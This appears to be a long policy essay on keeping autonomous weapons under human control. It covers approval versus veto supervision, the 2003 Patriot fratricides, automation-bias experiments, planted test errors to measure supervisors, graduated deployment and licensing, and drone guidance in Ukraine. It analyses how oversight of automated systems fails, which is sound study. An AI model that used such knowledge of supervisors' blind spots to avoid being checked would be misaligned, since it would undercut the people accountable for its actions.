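Users can also ask for features that help them calibrate their trust. Experts surveyed in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) wanted artificial teammates to monitor for conditions in which those systems were likely to fail and to warn people not to rely on them there. The requirement is sensible, but engineers still find it hard to build systems that recognise when their context has changed.

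Consulting soldiers doesn't guarantee that they will accept the product. The US Army developed its IVAS augmented-reality goggles through repeated trials with troops, but in 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the Army had not defined how much user acceptance was enough, and warned that it could waste up to $21.88 billion on goggles that soldiers might not want to use. Weapons also take years to develop, so the soldiers who advised on one may have left before it arrives, and their successors would need their own training. Soldiers' wishes also don't show whether a weapon is safe for civilians. The cadets' first thought was to mount a weapon on Spot's back, which the manufacturer forbids.

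### Which weapons could have handlers

Handlers are most plausible for weapons that an army owns in small numbers, uses many times, changes slowly and keeps near the same people. An armed ground robot that stays with one platoon would qualify, and an uncrewed aircraft that always flies with the same squadron might too. The platoon could work with the robot unarmed for months while its handler logged her predictions and checked them against what it did. In the interview with Increment, Danks calls for a person to make a go/no-go decision before a weapon starts its mission, because it may be impossible to recall afterwards. A handler with such a log would have good grounds for that decision. Handlers are least suited to single-use munitions, especially if an army launches thousands of them and changes their software every week.

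A good handler would also know when her experience no longer applies. Wood says that people who know a system well understand that they cannot be sure how it will behave in a new environment. If the platoon moved from familiar farmland into a crowded port, the handler might keep the robot back, and her comrades would have good reason to trust that decision. They would have much less reason to trust the robot if conditions changed after she had released it.

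## Human supervision with the power to intervene

A handler who decides whether to release a weapon cannot foresee everything it will encounter afterwards. A person who stays in contact with the weapon might stop a bad attack that nobody anticipated. Supporters of human supervision accept that the weapon will sometimes make mistakes and count on someone to catch them.

### Approval and veto

Scharre classifies supervision by what the weapon does while a person decides. With a human "in the loop", the weapon proposes an attack and waits for approval. With a human "on the loop", it attacks unless someone stops it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene in time.

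Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon that waits for approval is not autonomous, so requiring approval for every attack removes the autonomy rather than making it trustworthy. Giving a human supervisor a veto leaves the weapon autonomous and lets it act within seconds.

The difference between requiring a supervisor's approval and giving her only a veto matters most when she is overloaded. Suppose a group of drones proposes 240 attacks an hour and she can properly check 60 of them. If the drones need her approval and she approves only attacks she has checked, the other 180 don't happen. If she has only a veto, those 180 go ahead unchecked. If 1 proposal in 100 is wrongful, nearly two of those unchecked attacks each hour will be wrongful.

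### What a supervisor needs

To catch the weapon's mistakes, a supervisor needs:

- an accurate picture of the situation, preferably from sources other than the weapon's own sensors and databases;
- a sense of the system's limits, so that she knows when to look harder;
- enough time to notice a problem, understand it and get a command to the weapon;
- the authority to refuse an attack, even if a target may escape and her commander is impatient;
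- a manageable number of decisions.

A mistake early in the 2026 war against Iran shows why independent sources matter. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, American forces hit a girls' school that their records labelled a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. An officer who checked the target against the same records would have found no reason to object.

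Even a well-informed supervisor can have too many decisions to make. If twenty drones each request an attack on a vehicle every five minutes, one supervisor receives four requests a minute. She has 15 seconds to find each vehicle on her screen, judge whether it is military, look for people nearby and answer.

Requests also tend to bunch. If they arrive at random and each decision takes her 12 seconds, queueing theory gives an average wait of 24 seconds before she looks at a request. If she slows to 14 seconds, the average wait rises to more than a minute and a half. A lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 400 metres in 24 seconds, so the request may be out of date by the time she reaches it. If a careful check takes a full minute, the twenty drones would keep four supervisors constantly busy, and the army would need more to handle the busiest periods.

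Armed forces are buying AI partly to reduce the number of people involved. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, American software that combines sensor data and helps officers identify targets. About twenty people using it performed comparably to a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the output is the same, each person is responsible for about a hundred times as many targets. NOTUS writes that Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, though many officers presumably shared the work.

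### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot missile system has a mode for each kind of supervision. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, has described it as automated with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen during the invasion of Iraq, where their job was to shoot down ballistic missiles. The batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

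Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their display indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado.

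Several things had gone wrong before that minute began. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

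Scharre notes that a person still had to approve the launch, and did. American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry criticised the US Army's training, which taught Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but gave them little practice in identifying false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

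After this, commanders had the batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. This safeguard failed on 2 April. The engineering psychologist John Hawley, who had worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s, explains why in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The system reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

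The official American summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account. It says one battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then also reported a missile. Each site's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches.

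*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, suggests a way to reconcile the two accounts. When Patriot radars were close together and tracking the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks. If that happened here, the batteries' reports were not independent, and their agreement should not have made anyone more confident in them.

### What investigators concluded about training and trust

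The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and destroyed at least eight. They also shot down two friendly aircraft in some 41,000 coalition sorties, or about one in every 20,000. Such misidentifications were rare, but they accounted for 2 of Patriot's 11 engagements, by Hawley's count, because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1.

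The board found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, a policy suited to heavy missile attacks but not to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended new software, displays and training to give operators more control.

Hawley is less confident that more control would be enough. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to fight a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space, where there are few friendly aircraft. After Patriot's apparent successes in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army came to rely on that mode, then reduced the training and experience of its crews. Hawley had warned about this in a 1992 paper. A member of the investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

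According to Hawley, crews drilled by rote until they could carry out a launch correctly, but did not learn to judge whether to launch. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The general who asked for his help after the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley is no longer sure what adequate training would look like, because people are so bad at staying alert when nothing happens.

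The Army has since added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the courses were not much longer, that soldiers still left the job before they became proficient, and that similar mistakes recurred in tests that departed from the script. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, had reported for fiscal year 2010 that the system was too complex for its operators' capabilities and training.

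*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on designers and buyers. Operational testing had shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody fixed the fault or taught crews about it. More experienced operators probably would not have helped much, according to the study, because they had so little time and information with which to overrule the computer.

The British finding about delay suggests that this is too pessimistic, at least for the Tornado. The crew only had to doubt the symbol long enough for it to change, without working out what the object was. But if it had been a real anti-radiation missile, the delay might have killed them, so a general instruction to be sceptical would not have solved their problem. They needed to know that this particular classification was often unreliable.

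### Experiments on automation bias

The Patriot crews' readiness to believe the computer is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, when a person follows bad advice. A supervisor with a veto is especially prone to omission errors, because doing nothing lets the attack go ahead.

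In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight and gave some of the students an automated aid. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without it.

In the largest military experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked roughly 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly or wholly obscured aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, participants then saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described some advisers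 as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Since the advice was wrong about as often as it was right, it would have contradicted their first answer about half the time. If they rarely changed an answer that the adviser agreed with, they changed their answers in nearly half of the disagreements.

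Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background in AI switched in 20 per cent of rounds with AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background and 16 per cent for those with the most. They interpret this pattern as distrust among people who know nothing about AI, overconfidence among those who know a little, and better judgement among those who know a lot.

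Switching to follow an adviser was often sensible, though, because participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, barely better than chance. A better measure is how often people accepted wrong advice after answering correctly. The experiment also gave them no second sensor to consult, so it shows how readily people defer to a machine but not whether they would fail to check its advice when they could.

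In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were similar in age and education. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated, with less overreliance and less unwarranted distrust. This is encouraging because many cadets will command soldiers who use such systems.

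Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. Timing could also explain it. The public took part by mid-2023, and AI chatbots became part of ordinary student life over the next two years, so the cadets may have had more practice with AI. Fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Because it took about 12 minutes, it is also a poor test of vigilance over a long watch.

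A more accurate weapon may also make its supervisor less likely to catch its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In a hypothetical example, engineers reduce a weapon's wrongful proposals from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The supervisor, who now sees hardly any mistakes, catches 30 per cent of them instead of 90 per cent. Out of 10,000 proposals, wrongful attacks fall only from 10 to 7, even though the weapon makes a tenth as many wrongful proposals.

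### What a rising approval rate means

When a supervisor approves more of a weapon's proposals, the weapon may have improved or she may be missing more of its bad proposals, and her commander cannot tell which from the approval rate alone. Suppose she approved 90 per cent of proposals in January and 99 per cent in June. Her rate would rise this way if bad proposals fell from 10 per cent to 1 per cent and she rejected all of them. It would also rise this way if 10 per cent were still bad and she now caught only one in ten, in which case she would approve 90 bad proposals out of every 1,000 the weapon made.

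The approval rate cannot distinguish these cases because it combines three unknown quantities. Let *e* be the share of proposals that are bad, *c* the share of bad ones she rejects and *f* the share of good ones she rejects. Her overall rejection rate is then

*r* = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

The army can measure *c* and *f* by planting proposals whose right answers it already knows, and then work out how often the weapon is wrong:

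*e* = (*r* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

Suppose the supervisor rejects 1 per cent of all proposals and none of the planted good ones. If she rejects 95 per cent of the planted errors, about 1 per cent of the weapon's proposals are bad. If she rejects only 10 per cent of the planted errors, about 10 per cent of the weapon's proposals are bad, and she has largely stopped checking. If she rejects good and bad proposals equally often, the formula doesn't work, because her rejections contain no information about the weapon.

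Airports already do something similar. Their X-ray machines sometimes insert the image of a gun or bomb into a picture of a real bag, then tell the screener afterwards that it was a test. Planted errors may also keep people alert. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in pictures that resembled airport X-rays. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did. So if an army stopped planting errors, its supervisors would probably catch fewer real ones.

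Planted errors have to look like the weapon's real mistakes, or supervisors will learn to spot the test. The software must also ensure that a planted target never leads to a real attack. *Machine Failing* describes how data from a training tape contributed to a 1979 false alert of a Soviet nuclear attack. The army would also need to repeat the measurement. Richard and colleagues point out that operators can calibrate their reliance on a system only if they know how well it performs, and an adaptive system's performance may change.

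### When people catch the machine's mistakes

Defenders of supervision can say that the Patriot crews lacked almost everything a supervisor needs. People catch errors that machines miss, especially when the task is slow and the display is well designed. If a weapon proposes three attacks a day, a supervisor can spend ten minutes on each, look through a second camera and call a nearby unit. She may also know that a market opens on Thursdays or that a friendly convoy is running late.

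Knowledge of that kind may have prevented a nuclear war. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Scharre recounts that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would begin a nuclear war with only five, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches. Petrov had only minutes to decide, but he had a good reason for doubt that did not depend on the satellites.

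A bad display can take this advantage away. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

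*Machine Failing* attributes more of the error to the display. Several of the crew reported that the airliner was descending, as an attacker might, when it was climbing. They may have misread its decreasing distance as decreasing altitude, or the computer may have given the airliner a new track number without alerting them, so that they looked up a different aircraft. A clear sign that the airliner was climbing, or an alert that its number had changed, might have prevented the mistake. Training does not remove the need for such features. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

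Ray Ramos, a former platoon leader in the US Army Rangers, draws on his own mistake to defend human judgement. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), he recalls a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team seemed to confirm the enemy's position. He authorised his men to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports. But he argues that in close combat, only people can judge what someone intends, such as whether a child crouching by a road is playing or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

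Using the machine to check the person is a good idea because it leaves the person with an active task. But Ramos was on the mountain with his men, while a supervisor watching a street through a drone's camera has less information. Much of the judgement Ramos wants to preserve may not be possible remotely.

### Speed, jamming and the pressure to remove the person

A Defense Department official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". The Pentagon's directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", not human approval of every attack. Two military pressures also discourage such approval.

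Speed is one limit on human supervision. Hawley accepts that a high level of automation is necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which would overwhelm operators who tried to control each interception. Operators who trust the system too little can also do harm by not letting it act in time. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The rule protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley says it effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that the batteries had to stop.

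The other pressure is jamming. If a drone cannot attack without approval, an enemy can stop it from attacking by blocking its radio. This gives its owners a strong reason to let it continue alone, as Russia's V2U reportedly does. Some drones in Ukraine instead unwind a fibre-optic cable as they fly, which cannot be jammed, but the cable limits their range and can snag or break.

Armies can also compromise by having a person approve the target before the drone enters the jammed area. This gives the supervisor time to make a real choice. But a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes three minutes to cross the last five kilometres. If a bus pulls up beside the target during that time, the supervisor can't see it or call off the attack.

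## Graduated deployment

Graduated deployment means fielding an autonomous weapon in steps of rising risk or independence, with each step depending on the weapon's record in the one before. An army that cannot supervise every attack could start by using its weapons where mistakes do little harm. The main advantage of this approach is that it produces evidence from real service, which no test range can supply.

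### Four ladders

Proposals for graduated deployment differ in what they change from one step to the next.

| What changes | Early stage | Later stage | What gets harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Open sea or empty desert | Farmland, then towns | More objects resemble targets, and more people are at risk |
| Target | Incoming missiles | Vehicles, then people | The weapon has to judge status and intentions |
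| Control | The weapon recommends attacks | It attacks unless a supervisor objects, then without contact | Fewer people can catch its mistakes |
| Number | A few units | Hundreds or thousands | Shared faults do more damage |

A weapon can have a lot of autonomy in one respect and little in another. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode fires without human approval, but only at fast objects approaching a ship. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, argues that no single "autonomy level" captures such differences. It recommends that developers state separately who chooses the goal, what the machine can physically do and which limits operate outside the AI model.

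Relaxing one restriction at a time also makes failures easier to explain. If an army moves its drones from desert to farmland and stops requiring human approval for attacks in the same week, and the drones then attack a tractor, investigators will struggle to say which change was the mistake.

Whitney and Melville (2025), in *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe giving software control of a small satellite in stages. Engineers train the software on a simulated copy of the satellite, study why it acts as it does, and test it first on a ground model and then in orbit. In orbit, the software calculates what it would do but cannot act on it, so engineers can compare its choices with the satellite's actual behaviour. Later it would recommend actions for people to approve, and finally it would take only pre-approved types of action on its own. The project has carried out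 only the phases before the software gains any influence over the satellite. A weapon could follow the same stages but, unlike a satellite, it may have civilians around it.

### One step in detail

Suppose drones search an evacuated plateau for armoured vehicles, and an operator must approve each attack. The army wants to let the drones attack unless a supervisor objects. The place, the targets and the number of drones would stay the same.

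Before allowing this, the army would want a long run of good proposals from the current software. Reviewers should count proposals rather than attacks, because if an operator rejects ten proposed attacks on tractors, the record of attacks stays clean even though the drone cannot tell a tractor from a tank. By the formula for clean trials, 3,000 independent proposals without a wrongful one would support the claim that the error rate is below 0.1 per cent. The army would also check that its supervisors catch planted errors and that a command to stop reaches the drones in time.

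The army should also write down beforehand what would end the trial, because officers who have invested in a weapon will be tempted to explain failures away. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends fixing such stop conditions before supervised trials begin. Engineers would then deliberately introduce faults, such as conflicting sensor readings, and give the machine more autonomy only after it has handled them.

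During the trial, the drones would record every vehicle they assessed, including those they did not attack, along with the images, the software version and the supervisor's response. Soldiers or other aircraft would check what the drones had hit.

An officer outside the unit would then decide whether to make the change permanent. She would check whether the results meet the written conditions and still apply to the drones in service. At 20 proposals a day, the drones would take 150 days to make 3,000. If engineers retrain the target recogniser every week, each version makes only 140 proposals, which can only support a claim that its error rate is below about 2 per cent.

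The army would require approval again if it confirmed a wrongful attack, the enemy introduced a new decoy, families returned to the plateau or the recogniser changed significantly. Permission to operate without approval would also expire on a fixed date unless someone renewed it. Any return to required approval should apply to every drone with the same software, since they probably share the fault.

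### Licences for a mission and a place

In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) developed a general scheme of this kind for the US Air Force's research laboratory. They compare it to a driver's licence, which lets a person drive certain vehicles on public roads but not buses or motorcycles. An authority would license a machine, usually together with its human team, for specific missions in specific environments. Each licence would rest on a set of assurance cases covering effectiveness and security as well as safety.

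One example is a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route. High winds push it off course and make it misjudge its speed, so it may hit trees, buildings or power lines. The authority might first license it for light winds over flat ground. It would then license the drone separately for stronger winds and for obstructed ground, and only later for both together, because good results in each condition alone do not show that the drone can handle both at once.

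The drone could enter service as soon as it had a restricted licence that made it useful, perhaps for daytime flights in fair weather. Data from those flights would support wider licences, so testing would continue throughout the drone's life. If a machine learned in service, the authority would relicense it at intervals or after particular events. If the new licence was narrower than the old one, engineers might be able to reset the machine to its original state. If monitoring showed that the machine's decisions were getting worse, that could trigger a "recall", much as a car maker recalls a faulty model.

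Tate and colleagues would often use hindsight to score a machine's behaviour in the field. Choosing a good path across rough ground is difficult, but anyone can see afterwards that getting stuck was a bad outcome. Hindsight helps less with attacks, because a drone's owners may never find out who was in the lorry it destroyed.

The framework was a research proposal. Tate and colleagues concluded in 2016 that existing methods were not yet adequate for fielding autonomous systems that learn. They found few practical tools for combining licences for separate parts into a licence for the whole machine, or for designing efficient tests after each change.

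### Evidence that expires

A driver's licence can last for years because most drivers change slowly. Later proposals assume that evidence about an AI system goes out of date much sooner. Richard and colleagues describe the decision to field an AI agent as a "continuing act". One method they review is to keep a frozen copy of the system as approved and regularly give it the same inputs as the fielded system. If their outputs drift apart, the fielded system has changed, even if nobody has updated it. The frozen copy matters because a monitor that keeps adjusting its baseline for normal behaviour can miss a slow decline.

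A large enough difference could automatically reopen the approval. Richard and colleagues say nobody has yet settled how much change should lead to new tests, a return to an earlier version or withdrawal from service.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent's promotion to greater autonomy cannot rely on evidence that has expired, that other evidence has contradicted, or that would no longer apply to the system after the promotion. Skill at analysis does not by itself show that an agent can safely act alone, so a drone's good recommendations would help the case for letting it attack without approval but would not be enough. The promotion rules still need experimental testing.

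*ARC* (2026), a licensing scheme for robots, does not accept evidence from one class of environment as grounds for approval in a more demanding one, so a good record in institutions cannot justify putting a robot in people's homes. It also sets a lower limit on autonomy for robots that keep learning. The scheme has no route to approval for the highest of its six levels, operation with no supervision or limits, because the available evidence cannot support it.

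Tate and colleagues, by contrast, expect success in easier modes to add to confidence in harder ones. Which view is right depends on what the evidence is about. Flights over desert can show that a drone's engine and radio work, and both will probably work over farmland too, but those flights show very little about whether the drone can tell a tractor from a tank.

### What a clean record is worth at the next stage

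Suppose a weapon makes 3,000 independent decisions in the desert without a wrongful one, which supports an error rate below 0.1 per cent there. The army then moves it to farmland, where a tenth of the cases are new in kind, such as combine harvesters or families on trailers. Let *q* be the share of new cases, *e*₁ the error rate on familiar cases and *e*₂ the error rate on new ones. The overall rate is

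*r* = (1 − *q*)*e*₁ + *q**e*₂

If the weapon gets 5 per cent of the new cases wrong, its overall error rate on farmland is at least 0.1 × 5 per cent, or 0.5 per cent, even if it never errs on a familiar case. That is five times the limit that the desert record supported.

More desert data would not help. Three million clean decisions there would push *e*₁ close to zero but provide no information about *e*₂. The desert record is equally consistent with a weapon that handles every harvester correctly and one that attacks them all.

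A short trial on farmland could also easily miss the problem. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, there is about a 60 per cent chance that 100 decisions will all be correct. The army would need about 600 decisions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error, and should expect about three wrongful attacks among them.

Testers can do much better if they know which cases are new. They could bring harvesters and trailers to a range and test a disarmed weapon on them, so nobody would get hurt. If the weapon errs on 5 per cent of such cases, 59 independent examples would give the same 95 per cent chance of exposing the fault. This method works only for kinds of cases that somebody has thought of.

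### The X-62A, from simulator to dogfight

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme is a well-documented case of moving AI from simulation to live flight. It taught AI programs to fly dogfights, which are close-range fights between aircraft. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) explains that the programme began with dogfights because human pilots must master basic manoeuvres before they take on harder missions. In August 2020 the AI program that won the trials beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator.

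In December 2022, programs from four teams flew the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16, against simulated enemies with simulated weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulator's results. DARPA saved a year or more by skipping a planned intermediate stage with smaller aircraft. The decision was reasonable because a safety pilot sat in the X-62A, ready to take over. A single-use attack drone carries no safety pilot, so an army could not justify skipping a stage in the same way.

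The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). By the end, the X-62A was flying against a human-piloted F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes how the teams began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

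The flights are weak statistical evidence. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that they retrained the AI daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight, so each flight tested a somewhat different system. Even if one unchanged program had completed 21 independent flights without a failure, that would rule out only failure rates above about 13 per cent.

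The Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told Kohler that every lesson from the programme applies to any task one could give an autonomous system. That may be true of lessons about testing such systems safely, but not of the AI's performance. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, points out that the X-62A did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries.

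In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that AI was now flying F-16s from the ordinary fleet. Nearly six years after the simulator victory, human pilots were still aboard, with a kit that let them switch between human and AI control. Later tests will involve several AI agents and fights beyond visual range. The programme's manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how far combat AI can be trusted in real war.

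### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Ukraine has moved faster because Russian jamming kept cutting the link between its drones and their pilots. With terminal guidance, a pilot chooses a target, then the drone locks on and steers itself through the final approach. Such a drone is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, citing a CSIS report, says the software takes over for the last 100 to 1,000 metres and raises the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent.

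Breaking Defense (2025) put the number of drones with this guidance at about 10,000, or 0.5 per cent of purchases. The report's author, Kateryna Bondar, estimated that Ukraine's armed forces wanted at least half of the drones they bought in 2025 to have it. That would be about a million drones, a hundredfold increase in a single year.

AI targeting also spread to new kinds of drone, reaching short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, according to Trench Art. RSIS (2026) describes drones with ranges of 30 to 200 kilometres that home in on their targets semi-autonomously, and cites 130 strikes by drones of this range on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. Human pilots initially flew Ukraine's interceptor drones, which ram or blow up incoming attack drones. Varenikova (2026) reports that interceptors have since made dozens of AI-assisted strikes,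 and that with more autonomy they could launch automatically when radar detects an attack. Interception is a sensible place to try more autonomy because incoming drones carry no crew.

Ukrainian units could see at each step whether the drones hit more often. But a hit rate measures how well a drone reaches the vehicle its pilot chose, which is poor evidence of how well it would choose targets itself. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reported that the AI in use improved particular functions but did not yet provide full autonomy. The Institute for the Study of War wrote in June 2025 that drones with machine learning still needed an operator to identify targets and adapt the drones to new conditions. One Ukrainian pilot told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with moving vehicles.

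Varenikova reports that some newer systems can single out enemy soldiers. Letting a drone decide which people to attack would be a large step on two ladders at once, and the guidance record would do little to justify it.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is reorganising its forces to field such weapons faster. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" and let soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs adapt their equipment quickly. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Pentagon has requested $74 billion for drones and counter-drone technology as part of an attempt to triple spending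 on autonomous warfare.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that under a 30 November memo the Pentagon plans to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December, choose a commander by 7 January and reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

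Joining buyers and users in one organisation could help graduated deployment. Tate and colleagues thought that licensing would need much better coordination between test organisations and units in the field, and a single command might send fault reports to engineers within days. But it would also put the people who judge whether a weapon is ready closer to the people who most want to use it. The published deadlines apply to the command itself, not to any particular weapon. Whether the command deploys weapons in stages will depend on the conditions for moving a weapon from one stage to the next, which the Pentagon has yet to make public.

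### Enemies, haste and rare disasters

Early use of a weapon lets the enemy learn about it too. The first drones to crash behind enemy lines give engineers there intact sensors and software to study. An enemy who finds a weakness may also wait to exploit it until the weapon is in service in large numbers, in which case the early record will overstate how well the weapon performs later. Adaptation can take months or less. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Russia's guided bombs became significantly more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming. A record that an army collected before the enemy's latest change no longer reflects current battlefield conditions.

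Short stages also tend to miss rare disasters. If a shared software flaw makes every drone attack wrongly on one day in a thousand, a 90-day stage has only about a 9 per cent chance of revealing it. Adding more drones does not help, because they all share the flaw. If the force then expands from 10 drones to 1,000, the undetected flaw will do a hundred times as much damage.

Gathering enough evidence at each rung also takes a long time. Suppose each of the four ladders has three rungs. A weapon that starts at the bottom of each needs eight separate steps to reach the top of all four. If each step requires 3,000 decisions at 20 a day, the climb takes 1,200 days, or more than three years. An army that expects its enemy to climb faster has a strong reason to skip rungs, and soldiers may die while it waits for evidence. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI could lead battlefield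 decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

Reducing a weapon's autonomy is harder than expanding it, because once drones can attack without approval, the army will have moved many of the operators to other work and planned around the faster pace. Commanders can still reverse a step. The US Air Force did so when it restricted the Patriot batteries in 2003, but only after three airmen had died.

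### Testing on people who did not agree to it

Drug trials also proceed in stages, from a few volunteers to large groups of patients, but the participants agree to take part. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 made voluntary consent a basic condition of experiments on people. Civilians who live near the first deployments of an autonomous weapon do not consent and may not know the weapon is there.

Starting in sparsely populated areas reduces the number of people at risk, but it exposes whoever remains to the least-proven version of the weapon. These are likely to be herders, farmers and people too old or poor to leave. Later users of the weapon and civilians elsewhere benefit from what the army learns there.

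Defenders can reply that the law of war does not require civilians' consent for any weapon. If the army would otherwise shell the area, a new drone may make the people there safer. Medicine has a partial parallel in American rules that since 1996 have allowed some emergency research on patients who cannot consent, provided that existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory and the patients themselves may benefit. The researchers must also consult the community beforehand. An army with good evidence that its new weapon harms fewer bystanders than the old one could make a similar argument about benefit, though it could seldom consult anyone openly.

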